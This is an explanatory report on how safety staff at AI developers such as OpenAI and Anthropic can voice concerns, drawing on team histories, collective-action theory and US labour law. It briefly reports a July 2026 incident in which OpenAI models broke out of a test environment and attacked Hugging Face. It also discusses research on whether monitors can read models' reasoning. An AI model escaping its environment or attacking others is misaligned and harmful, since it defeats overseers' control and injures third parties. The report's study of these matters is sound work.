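# Employee voice and the independence of safety work at AI developers

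## Why safety staff at AI developers may need independence

Employee voice is any way staff try to change what their employer does while staying in their jobs. AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Employee voice at these companies matters most for safety staff, who do the testing, monitoring, research and risk reporting meant to keep AI models from causing serious harm. They are paid in salary and shares by the companies whose products they test. They run their experiments on the companies' chips, and the managers who act on their findings are often also responsible for the next launch. Since 2024, several former safety employees have argued publicly that this arrangement fails. The companies have answered that it works, or that integrating safety staff more closely with the rest of the company would work better.

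### What safety staff do, and where it collides with the product

Much of the safety work happens around launches. According to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026), OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in 2023 to find out whether its most advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological threats, or act with growing autonomy. The company rates such capabilities under its own Preparedness Framework. In September 2026 it rated a model named Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, the first time it had used that level. Other staff write the system card, the safety report published with a major release.

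Some safety work isn't tied to a launch date. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies from three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, describes their work. Tomek Korbak studied whether the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers stays readable enough for people to spot misbehaviour, and helped trace why this had become harder in models of Astra's class. Jasmine Wang co-led a programme of safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Mikita Balesni worked on tests of whether models follow human intentions. Korbak and Balesni also helped investigate a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

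Safety work conflicts most obviously with release dates. If a test turns up something odd a week before launch, the developer has to either move the launch or leave the test unfinished. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in October 2026. He oversaw them for 12 launches in three and a half years at the company, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. That averages one launch every three and a half months. He thought the pace was too fast for the care the work needed. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it has to slow down.

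Safety experiments need computing power, which is scarcer than time. They run on the same processors that train the next model and serve paying customers, so any computing power given to a safety team visibly leaves less for those uses.

Conflicts over research direction are harder for an outsider to see. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni had raised concerns inside OpenAI about possible new model designs that could speed up progress but make the systems harder to understand or control. OpenAI's research leaders did not dismiss the concerns, and said that keeping models open to monitoring would take a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. But without that commitment, a company that gives up a faster design slows only its own progress.

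Deciding what staff may publish or show to outsiders is similarly difficult. A model's design is among a developer's most valuable secrets, and a leak would help rivals who may be less careful, but outside checks depend on disclosure. Anthropic gave the testing organisation METR access close to that of an employee but excluded model architectures because of the risk of leaks. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share from a pilot there. Criticism of the company can cause trouble even where no trade secret is at stake. Fortune (2024) covered the policy researcher Miles Brundage's departure from OpenAI and his difficulties over publishing. It also reported that chief executive Sam Altman had rebuked Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-authoring a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company.

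A manager with a fixed stock of chips and a launch in three weeks has to weigh nearly certain revenue against an uncertain harm that would fall mostly on other people. Even an honest manager may misjudge this, usually by giving the harm too little weight.

### How many people do this work

No developer publishes how many of its employees work on safety. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) reports an estimate by Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, which Olson requested after the companies declined to provide figures. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources, and counted 373 people in safety-related work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI combined, a little over 3% of their more than 11,000 employees. Of the 373, 119 were at Anthropic.

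This is the best current estimate, but it could be too high or too low. Glass.ai included people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts and even participants in bug bounties, who earn rewards for finding flaws. It must also have missed people whose profiles say little. *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Mint's reprint of the column, reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the figures too low but again gave none of their own. xAI did not respond.

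A narrower definition gives far smaller numbers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that OpenAI had 15 full-time-equivalent technical safety researchers and Google DeepMind had 30. Those figures are based partly on research agendas and published output, so they will undercount people whose work stays internal. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people at the company had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system as capable as any person) and that the number had dropped to about 16 that year. These counts measure different groups, so comparing them cannot show a trend. By any of them, safety staff are a small minority and could not win a vote of the whole workforce without persuading many colleagues who build products.

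### Five ways to act

Staff who think safety work is losing out to other priorities can respond in several ways without leaving. The least formal is a network of colleagues who share concerns, draft letters or coordinate what they will say, with no charter, officers or legal standing. Such a network is easy to start and hard for management to abolish, but management has no obligation to answer its members.

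A professional section is a self-governing body of specialists inside an organisation that has its own standards and chooses its own officers. Safety researchers could form one, and its authority would rest on their expertise. A staff council is elected more widely, by all or part of the workforce. The employer informs and consults it, and in some cases it can give or refuse consent.

A union is an organisation of workers, independent of the employer, that acts and bargains for its members. Its bargaining power depends heavily on recognition, which means that the employer accepts, voluntarily or under an order, that the union bargains for a defined group of staff called the bargaining unit.

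A whistleblower is a person who reports wrongdoing or danger at work, inside the organisation or outside it. One employee with a document can do this without organising with colleagues, but bears the risk of retaliation, which means dismissal or other harm for having reported. The five can overlap in some respects. A union can support a whistleblower, and most formal bodies probably begin as informal networks.

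### Five questions about independence

A company can call a team independent without giving it much, and a team without the label may have real protection. Five questions get at the difference, whether the body in question is a company department, a professional section or an elected council:

1. Who appoints and removes its members? People whom a product executive can replace have a reason to anticipate that executive's wishes.
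2. Who controls its budget? For AI research this means computing power at least as much as money.
3. To whom does it report? A warning that has to pass through the head of the project it concerns may arrive softened, or late.
4. What can it stop? The answer can range from nothing, through a right to delay, to a veto over training or release.
5. What may it disclose, and to whom, if the company overrules it?

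Independence has drawbacks. A safety body that management cannot remove may be wrong for years, and a body with the power to stop launches can stop a harmless one. Independence is worth having only if the people who have it also know the systems well.

### Superalignment, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI's Superalignment team is the case with the fullest public record. OpenAI announced the team in *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023), with the goal of solving the core technical problems of keeping AI systems much smarter than people under human control within four years. The team planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability, then use large amounts of computing power to scale up that researcher's work. Along the way, the team would use AI systems to help judge other AI systems, search models for problematic behaviour and problematic internal workings, and deliberately train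 misaligned models to check that its methods caught them. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over the next four years.

OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power left the team's budget unclear. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that the team never received anything close to 20%. One of them said that nobody had defined how to calculate the figure. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. Because the promise was based on the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, either fixed yearly amount would shrink as a share of the total as the company grew. Once OpenAI had four times as much computing power, the 20% would come to 5% of its capacity and the 5% to 1.25%.

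In practice, the team's share came out of the company's ordinary allocation, which management reassessed every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity, but Kahn's sources said leadership routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn's request for comment.

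OpenAI also controlled who was appointed to the team and who was removed. It had put Ilya Sutskever, its cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, in charge. In May 2024, after both had resigned, it told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was disbanding the team and would reassign them.

The team's access to the top seems to have depended on Sutskever himself. He sat on the board until he took part in its failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, and he never returned to work. Kahn's sources said that the team had lost the only member with enough standing to win arguments over computing power. Five of them said that the shortages then got worse, while another said that the team had faced them from the start. If the second account is right, even a chief scientist with a board seat could not secure the promised resources.

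The announcement gave the team research tasks but no say over any launch. Other parts of the company worked on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT.

The team could publish its research but had no similar outlet for complaints about resources. OpenAI said it planned to share the team's research broadly, and in December 2023 the team published a paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. Leike made his complaints public only after he had resigned, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Kahn's sources would speak only anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time contained a nondisparagement clause, which barred criticism of the company, and allowed OpenAI to take back the equity of anyone who broke it. Altman said he had not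 known of the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was changing the paperwork.

So the team had prestige and a published budget, but management could change any answer the team had to the five questions. The evidence is limited because most of the witnesses are anonymous and several may have had grievances. But Leike's account is on the record, all of Kahn's sources agreed on the shortfall, and OpenAI did not offer a figure to contradict them. The cause of the shortfall is less certain. Either indifference to safety or a chip shortage that affected every team would explain it.

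### The teams that followed

The AGI Readiness team, which worked on preparing for artificial general intelligence, ended in October 2024 when Brundage left. Fortune reported that part of its work passed to OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and Brundage did not say where the other staff would go. The Mission Alignment team lasted until February 2026. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and resigned that July, according to Gizmodo.

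Days later, OpenAI made a larger change. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the safety teams would now answer to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety, and that Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving. By Stan's count, this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

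The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026 and divided the team's subjects among senior staff in existing teams. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson denied this, saying that the team still existed and that the leaders for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In both accounts, different people are responsible for different risks.

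In October 2026 OpenAI brought back Aleksander Madry, its former head of Preparedness, to work on safety alongside its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Madry said the challenge had to become a central priority. His return may well strengthen the work, but like the earlier closures, it depends on a decision that OpenAI's leaders are free to reverse.

### The case for spreading safety staff out

Even if all these events happened as described, the companies have a serious argument for integrating safety work with their other work. Jackson Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, defended the July merger by arguing that safety work should be part of model development and should shape launch decisions. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had made a similar argument after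 Leike's resignation, when they called for a tight feedback loop and more testing of models under development. Anthropic objected to the Glass.ai count on similar grounds, saying that safety ran through all its key teams and was "not siloed into one function".

One argument for placing safety engineers inside the training team is that they can spot a problem while it is still easy to fix, and can change the data or the reward signal directly. A separate department may see the model only when it is nearly finished, understand it less well, and be able only to object. The Superalignment team's experience gives this argument some support, since the team's distance from the product did not protect it and may have made its requests easier to refuse.

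However, the embedded engineer's manager is usually responsible for meeting the deadline. Dividing the work also lets each group judge its own risk acceptable while nobody adds up the risks. Constantin made this point about Preparedness, writing that no single team now had a complete view, though OpenAI would answer that Jain has one.

Part of the disagreement can be resolved by separating where safety staff sit from who controls their work. A safety engineer can work beside the training team every day while someone outside that team decides on her appointment, pay and access to chips. The remaining dispute is whether embedded staff need this outside control, and records that the developers already hold could do much to settle it. They could show how often safety findings changed a model or delayed a release before and after a merger, and what share of their requests for computing power safety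 teams won compared with product teams. They could also show whether anyone inside had given warning before something went wrong, and how far the warning got. If integrated teams changed models earlier and more often, and their warnings got through, the companies would have the better case. If testing was cut back as launch dates approached, or objections left no trace, the evidence would favour separate control.

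The little public evidence is mixed. OpenAI said that it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened safeguards, with the merged structure in place. But the delay followed the attack on Hugging Face, so it is hard to say whether the safety staff's place in the organisation made any difference, or whether public embarrassment would have had the same effect under any structure. Olson noted in March 2026, before the merger, that former staff at the big developers had said they rarely saw safety concerns hold a model back. That is a poor record for the older arrangement of separate teams, but it is a weak test of independence if those teams had no more power to stop a launch than Superalignment did.

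## Theory: quitting, speaking up and acting together

Superalignment's researchers asked OpenAI for more computing power, and Jan Leike eventually resigned. The economist Albert Hirschman called these two kinds of response voice and exit in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Voice means complaining, arguing or voting instead of leaving. Exit includes a customer buying elsewhere or an employee quitting.

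### Exit, voice and loyalty

Quitting puts pressure on an employer because replacing people costs money. If enough people leave over one policy, keeping it becomes more expensive than dropping it. But a manager learns little from a resignation about why the person left, and can attribute it to a better offer elsewhere. An employee who complains can explain the problem, but the complaint gives the manager no particular reason to act on it.

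Quitting and speaking up affect each other. An employee's complaint carries more weight if she might leave, but once she has left, she has no bargaining power with her old employer. The staff who worry most about safety also have the strongest reason to quit, so a few resignations on principle could leave a developer with fewer people inclined to object.

Loyalty, meaning attachment to the organisation, makes leaving harder, so people have more reason to try speaking up first. Hirschman originally assumed that where loyalty was absent, people gave up almost nothing by leaving, while speaking up took time and effort. He later qualified the second point, after the American protests that followed the invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings reminded him that speaking up is not always a burden. His assumption about leaving fails at AI developers, where leaving can mean giving up shares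 worth millions.

Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* turns the account into a game between an organisation's leaders and its members. Members can leave, and leaders can prevent this by choosing a policy the members like better. Preventing exit leaves a surplus, and members who have built up the capacity to take part in decisions get a share of it. Both leaving and building that capacity require some sacrifice.

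Exit can also prompt voice among those who stay. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could end humanity. He also gave up his shares, which, according to Fortune (2026), protected him from the charge of profiting from the company's coming stock market listing. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, then publicly backed his claim about the danger, and two more of the company's safety researchers echoed it, according to a second article in Fortune (2026). Coxon's departure prompted colleagues to speak up, but that falls short of changing company policy.

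### Unions as collective voice

Freeman and Medoff applied Hirschman's idea to the workplace in *The Two Faces of Unionism* (1979) and developed the argument at length in *What Do Unions Do?* (1984). They gave two reasons why employees need to use voice collectively. The first is that many working conditions, such as physical safety, are public goods. They benefit everyone, including people who didn't help to secure them, so any one employee has too little incentive to spend time on improving them. The second is fear. An employer can fire a lone protester, so people who aren't ready to leave may hide what they think.

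A union also changes whose preferences count. Freeman and Medoff argued that a company without one mainly tries to please the "marginal" worker, who would leave or join if conditions changed a little and who tends to be young and mobile. It can pay less attention to workers who cannot easily leave. A union with elected leaders has to consider all its members and will tend towards the preferences of members in the middle of the group. This would help a safety researcher who cannot easily leave, but only if those members agree with her.

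The "two faces" of the title are monopoly and voice. A union can use its control over labour to raise its members' pay above the competitive level, and it can also tell managers things they would not otherwise hear. The result depends partly on how managers respond. They may run the company better if they use bargaining to learn about problems, or worse if they simply fight the union.

David Lewin objected that this account puts too much weight on voice and too little on power, and he doubted that the benefits of voice fully offset the costs of monopoly. His point about power fits the Superalignment case well, because the team could ask for what it needed but could not impose consequences for a refusal.

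### Why people with a common interest may not act

Power usually requires many people acting together, and the economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why this is hard to bring about. When everyone in a large group wants the same thing, each member bears the full burden of her own effort but receives only a small part of what it achieves, and she benefits from everyone else's effort even if she does nothing. A rational, self-interested member therefore does nothing, even when the whole group agrees on the goal and how to reach it.

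Olson allowed that small groups may act voluntarily, though they usually do less than would be best for them, and the members with the most at stake tend to carry an unfair share of the burden. Large groups, he argued, need either compulsion or a "selective" incentive, a benefit that goes only to those who take part.

He found both in the history of unions. The early ones grew up in small workplaces such as printing shops and building sites, and the large steel and car factories were among the last that unions organised. Large unions then survived mostly by making membership compulsory. A few offered private benefits. The Amalgamated Society of Engineers, founded in Britain in 1851, paid its members sickness and unemployment benefit. But compulsion cannot start a union, because workers have to organise before they can enforce it. For safety staff, early selective incentives would more likely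 be legal help or a fund for people who lose their jobs.

Olson's theory may fit safety staff badly, since many of them are trying to protect strangers. Olson did not think it was particularly useful for studying philanthropic groups. But an unselfish person also wants her sacrifice to achieve something. If her resignation would change nothing, she may reasonably stay and do some good in her job.

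### An invented example

Suppose a developer plans to use a risky training method. The figures here are invented. Giving up the method would cost the company $30 million. Each researcher who left would lose $3 million of unvested equity and cost the company a net $2 million, counting the unvested shares it would get back.

If each departure costs a company $2 million and giving up a method costs it $30 million, the company will let one researcher quit rather than give up the method. With 15 researchers the two losses are equal. With 16 the departures would cost $32 million, so a company that believes the threat gives up the method. In general, the threat works when the number of leavers times the cost of each departure exceeds the cost of conceding.

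If the company concedes, nobody leaves and nobody loses equity. If it doesn't, the company loses $32 million and the researchers lose a total of $48 million. Conceding costs $30 million, so it saves the two sides a combined $50 million. Gehlbach's model has this kind of surplus.

Getting to 16 is hard because the first researcher to threaten alone puts $3 million at risk for nothing, and so does the second. If 40 people at the company dislike the method, each would prefer that 16 of the others took the risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that a subgroup that could gain by acting alone still faces its own collective action problem, perhaps made worse by a sense that everyone else is free riding. The 16 can't punish the other 24 by backing out without losing what they wanted themselves.

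### What a conditional pledge changes

A conditional pledge is a promise that binds only once enough others have made it. In the example, each researcher could promise to resign if the company uses the method and at least 16 people have signed. The first signer no longer has to act alone. If only nine people sign, the pledge binds none of them and they keep their equity, though they may still face trouble if their names leak.

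Employees are still tempted to free ride, since 24 of the 40 can stay off the list and benefit from the pledge. The pledge also doesn't force signers to leave. If the company refuses to give in once the pledge has been used, each signer must give up $3 million to keep her word, for a fight that may already be lost. The company will therefore expect some signers to stay. If it expects four in five to leave, 16 signatures amount to an expected loss of only $25.6 million, and the organisers need 19.

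A pledge with only the signatures it needs is also easy to defeat. If it needs 16 and has exactly 16, the company has to win back only one person before it takes effect, so a $1 million retention bonus could cancel a threat worth $32 million. With 25 signatures, the company would have to win back ten people. Keeping the names secret makes such offers harder to target, but it also makes backing out less embarrassing.

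*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (May 2026) proposes a pledge that would ask less of employees than resignation. Signers would stop working on more capable models for a set number of months once enough employees at each leading developer had signed. These developers include OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. Signers could take leave, walk out, or come to work and refuse everything except safety projects. A website would publish the number of signers at each company, with the companies' names hidden, and would reveal the signers' names only if the pledge took effect.

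The proposal leaves both numbers open and suggests a survey first to find out whether any version would attract signers. The organisers must also check that each signer works at a developer, a problem the proposal doesn't solve. There may be no entirely safe way to verify a work email address without the employer finding out.

### If automation makes researchers easier to replace

Now suppose that AI systems take over much of the research and a departure costs the company only $0.5 million. Sixty departures would cost as much as giving up the method, so the threat needs 61 signers. Together they would risk $183 million of equity, compared with $48 million for 16 signers. Glass.ai counted 119 safety staff at Anthropic, of whom 16 people are about one in seven and 61 are just over half. The organisers would be moving from what Olson calls a small group towards a large one.

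In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* (May 2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely made this argument about real companies. Researchers can now command very high pay because developers need them to train each new model, but they are working to automate their own jobs, so their leverage would disappear before other people's.

The direction is plausible but not certain. As long as AI systems still need human direction, the few people who can provide it might become harder to replace. If each departure cost $5 million, seven signers would be enough. Conceding could also become more expensive, because a method that speeds up automated research may be worth far more than $30 million. If progress came to depend mostly on computing power, even a large walkout might barely slow it.

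### Scott Alexander's case for organising

In November 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander urged safety-minded staff on his blog Astral Codex Ten to organise soon, because self-improving AI systems could start to make researchers obsolete as early as 2027. He thought two employees acting together would be enough to begin with, even without a recognised union, and said they could call themselves a research council if "union" sounded too hostile.

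His main reason is that good AI researchers are scarce. A company can replace striking workers when many others can do the same job, but he estimated that good AI researchers are worth tens of millions of dollars each and thought they were almost irreplaceable. If a dozen of the best threatened to leave, the company would want to negotiate even if the law didn't require it. Firing them would also make national news.

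Alexander also argued that organised staff could make a company's promises believable. Executives may sincerely promise to admit independent evaluators or set aside computing power for safety, but outsiders have little reason to trust them if nobody inside can object effectively when the company falls short. Staff who already trust their leaders could therefore organise to help them. This might have worked at OpenAI, where organised staff could have asked in July 2023 how the company would calculate the 20% of computing power it had promised to Superalignment, and asked again every quarter. In an older example from Lovely, Google agreed to an independent ethics board when it bought DeepMind in 2014, but the board met only once.

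The most ambitious part of the case is that staff at rival companies could act together. Suppose OpenAI's leaders want to build a looped transformer, a model that passes its work through the same layers repeatedly, which means less of its reasoning appears in text that people can check. They argue that Anthropic will build one first if OpenAI doesn't. OpenAI's staff could then ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike against the same design. If they would, neither company's leaders would have to fear that the other company was getting ahead.

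This deals with a problem Olson saw in ordinary unions. A firm that pays union wages may not survive against competitors that don't, so a union has an interest in organising the whole market. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the developers' position in similar terms.

The invented example shows how much such an agreement could matter. Suppose $20 million of the $30 million cost of giving up the method comes from losing ground to one rival that adopts it. If the rival's staff can prevent that adoption, giving up the method costs only $10 million, and six signers are enough instead of 16. Even after automation has cut the cost of a departure to $0.5 million, 21 would be enough.

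But the saving disappears if a third company uses the method. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander acknowledges that Meta or DeepSeek could still build the looped transformer, and that the agreement might be only borderline legal. He hopes it could at least give the industry a standard, or governments a starting point. Staff would also need to find out what the other company was really training, despite its secrecy.

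### Equity, visas and red lines

Scarcity explains why losing researchers would hurt the company, but not why they would carry out a threat to quit. The researchers who are hardest to replace usually have the most valuable pay packages, so the $2 million and the $3 million in the example would tend to rise together. A rival might make up for the shares a researcher loses by leaving, but she may then help a less careful company move faster.

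The risk is greater for researchers on work visas. In the United States, someone on an H-1B visa has about 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor. A non-profit could offer to hire people who resign, but it would need real work for them and might have to take on dozens at once. Union contracts in other industries provide partial solutions, such as strike funds, negotiated severance and protection for shares that vest during a dispute. Staff would have to win most of these protections before a crisis began.

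The wording of a pledge to resign may be a harder problem than the money staff would lose. Few people will give up millions because a model behaved badly in one test, so the red line has to describe something serious. But if it is too serious, the company may not cross it until resigning can no longer help. The line also has to be clear, because people can disagree about whether a company has crossed a vague one, such as "reckless development". Yet managers can work around a precise line. If staff promise to resign over looped transformers, for example, managers can approve a different design whose reasoning is just as hard to read.

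Staff could instead name a measurable property, such as how reliably monitors catch bad behaviour in a model's written reasoning, and let an outside adjudicator decide. That would make evasion harder, but people would then argue over the choice of test and adjudicator. Refusing one piece of work seems a better first step than mass resignation. Staff give up less, so they are more likely to do it, and they would still be at the company if the first red line turned out to be badly drawn.

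### Do staff want more caution than management?

All of this depends on staff using their power to slow development when managers would not. The public evidence that they would is weak. In 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. The statement did not call for a pause, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer.

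The signatories also disagreed with one another. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival required a coordinated slowdown, according to Axios. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction, The Decoder reports. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI worried about excessive controls.

Senior employees may even be more worried than junior ones. The computer scientist Cal Newport quotes Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, as writing that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." This is one insider's impression, and a worried executive may still feel unable to slow down alone. But it counts against the assumption that staff are cautious and their managers reckless.

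Equity makes resigning expensive, but supporting a delay can cost an employee fairly little. If a delay cut the company's value by 2%, the researcher with $3 million of unvested shares would lose $60,000 on paper. Some staff will oppose delays for reasons other than money. They may think the danger is exaggerated, expect AI to cure diseases, or fear that a worse company will take the lead. Mass action can also favour management, as in November 2023, when most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board brought back Sam Altman.

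Staff could still make a company more careful even if they are no more cautious than its managers on average. A staff body that can refuse risky work but cannot order anyone to speed up will add caution whenever its members notice a danger that management has missed or decided to accept. It will also cause some needless delays. A body that can bargain over everything, or lobby governments, might increase or reduce caution. For example, it could demand faster releases to protect the value of its members' shares, or oppose safety rules that their employer would have accepted.

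## Labour law: what technical staff may organise over

Staff at an AI developer can ask their employer for anything, but the law limits what the employer must discuss with them and what they can do without risking their jobs. The United States, the United Kingdom and Germany all distinguish the conditions of people's work from the product they make. Pay, hours and dismissal are conditions of work, while the release of a model is usually a product decision. Safety work involves both, so the employer's duties and the staff's protection can depend heavily on exactly what staff complain about.

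### Acting together without a union

Most private-sector employees in the US work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 forbids several reasons. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB, or the Board), a federal agency, enforces the Act.

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives employees the right to form unions, to bargain through representatives they choose, and to engage in other "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection". Concerted activities are actions employees take together or for one another. Section 8(a)(1) bars employers from interfering with these rights. Employees are therefore protected even without a union, as long as they act in concert and for their interests as employees.

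According to the NLRB's *Employee Rights*, the law protects two or more people who act together over their terms of employment. It also protects one person who acts on colleagues' authority, brings a group complaint to management or tries to start group action. In an example from the NLRB's *Protected Concerted Activity*, a worker at a vegetable packing plant was fired for taking colleagues' safety concerns to management and a government agency. The Board's staff brought a case, and the employer settled by reinstating the worker with full back pay.

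An employee who thinks the employer has broken the law files a charge with the Board. Regional staff investigate, and the general counsel, whom the president appoints separately from the Board's members, decides whether to prosecute. If so, an administrative law judge hears the case. The Board can reverse the judge's decision, and a federal appeals court can review and reverse the Board's ruling.

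### Do two employees have protection if they raise AI safety?

Two employees acting together are enough for concerted activity, but they must also pass the second test to have legal protection. People who want AI staff to organise often claim, wrongly, that any two employees who act together are protected.

The NLRB's *Orchard Park Health Care Center, Inc. d/b/a Waters of Orchard Park* (2004) shows how a complaint about safety can fail to qualify for legal protection. Parts of a nursing home near Buffalo, New York, had no central air conditioning, and in the first four days of July 2002 the home sent four patients to hospital. Carol Gunnersen, a nurse, dialled the state's patient care hotline and tossed the phone to Kathleen Reed, a nursing assistant. Reed posed as a resident's relative and reported that it was very hot, that several residents were dehydrated and that the staff had no water.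 The home suspended both women and then dismissed Reed.

The Board agreed that the two had acted together. It still dismissed the case, by three votes to two, because both had testified that they called about the patients' welfare and not about their own conditions of employment. The majority commended their actions and suggested that a state whistleblower law might help them instead.

One member of the majority, Meisburg, compared the patients' wellbeing to a factory's product. Factory workers may care about the goods they make, he wrote, but the nature of the goods is not a condition of their employment. An AI developer's lawyers could make the same argument about a model. The two dissenters thought a nurse's concern for patients necessarily involved her working conditions. Their view would help safety researchers, whose job is to find out whether the model is safe. The majority rejected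 it because it would cover any joint action about patient care.

The majority also explained why employees won some earlier cases that looked similar. In one, nurses complained about staffing levels, which determined how many patients each nurse cared for. In another, ambulance workers complained about inadequate equipment, which affected how they did their jobs and could have led to a lawsuit or the loss of a licence.

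By this reasoning, two researchers who write that a model could help someone build a biological weapon are complaining about the product. They have a better claim if they write that managers have cut their team too far to finish the required tests before launch. The Superalignment team's requests for computing power might have qualified as complaints about equipment, although its researchers did not risk being sued or losing a licence if they went without it. Staff who object that a research programme will automate their jobs are more clearly complaining about employment.

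Staff can't simply relabel a complaint about a model as one about working conditions, however. The NLRB looked at the objective facts of the phone call as well as the women's account of their motives. A group with genuine concerns about both the product and its own working conditions is better off raising both in its first letter, because it will be harder to add working conditions after the company has dismissed someone.

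### Appeals to governments and the public

In *Eastex, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1978), the Supreme Court gave employees more room to act on issues beyond their own company. A union at a Texas paper company wanted to hand out a newsletter at the plant during non-working time. One part urged employees to write to legislators against adding the state's "right-to-work" law, which banned compulsory union membership, to its constitution, and another criticised the president for vetoing a higher minimum wage. The Court rejected the company's argument that employees had protection only in disputes over things their own employer could change.

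The Court disagreed, holding that employees may support the staff of other employers and may go to courts, government agencies and legislators to protect their interests as employees. It upheld the Board's view that the minimum wage was one of those interests even though these workers already earned more, because a higher minimum tends to raise other wages. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, had made a similar ruling in *Kaiser Engineers, Petitioner, v. National Labor Relations Board, Respondent* (1976). The employer in that case had questioned staff about their protected activity and threatened reprisals.

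But the Supreme Court also assumed that at some point the connection with employees' interests becomes "so attenuated" that protection ends. It left the Board to decide where that point is, and the Board relied on that passage when it ruled against Reed and Gunnersen. The "Pacing the Frontier" appeal to the US government about automated AI research might or might not be protected. Automated research would affect the signers' jobs, but a signer who talks only about the danger to humanity leaves out the connection to employees' interests that she would need for protection.

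Employees who publicly criticise their employer's product can also lose legal protection for disloyalty. In the Jefferson Standard case (1953), the Supreme Court let a television company dismiss technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of its programmes. The technicians were in a contract dispute with the company, but the leaflets didn't mention it, and the Court treated the leaflets as disloyal. The nursing home made the same argument against Reed and Gunnersen. The Board didn't rule on this argument because it had already decided that the two weren't protected.

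The disloyalty rule has a reasonable basis, since a company cannot be expected to keep employing people who drive its customers away. But it fits safety staff badly, because their job is to find fault with the product. A researcher who tells a newspaper that her employer's model is dangerous would be in a stronger position if the statement were accurate and openly connected to a dispute over, for example, her team's staffing.

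### Supervisors, managers and professionals

Some of the people with the most influence over safety have no section 7 rights. The Act excludes supervisors, who have authority to hire, fire, discipline or direct others using their own judgment. A research lead who only coordinates a project may still count as an employee. US law also excludes managerial employees, who make company policy or have real discretion in carrying it out.

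A developer could argue that someone who decides whether a model has passed its safety threshold is a manager in this sense. The more authority the members of a professional section had, for example through a veto over releases, the easier it would be for the company to argue that they had no right to organise.

The Board may not put professional employees, whose work requires advanced knowledge and judgment, in a bargaining unit with other staff unless a majority of the professionals vote for it. AI researchers could therefore decide whether to join a unit with office staff, for example. The rule probably wouldn't separate safety researchers from the engineers who build products, since many people in both groups would count as professionals.

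### What the employer must bargain over

A union with majority support in its unit can require the employer to bargain in good faith over wages, hours and other terms and conditions of employment. The employer doesn't have to agree to anything, or to bargain over decisions about the basic direction of the business.

Two Supreme Court cases mark the limits of an employer's duty to bargain over business decisions. In Fibreboard (1964), the Court held that a manufacturer should have bargained before replacing its unionised maintenance workers with an outside contractor, because it had acted to cut labour costs and its basic operation had not changed. In First National Maintenance (1981), the Court held that a company did not have to bargain over closing part of its business. An employer must still normally bargain over the effects of such a decision on staff, such as severance pay.

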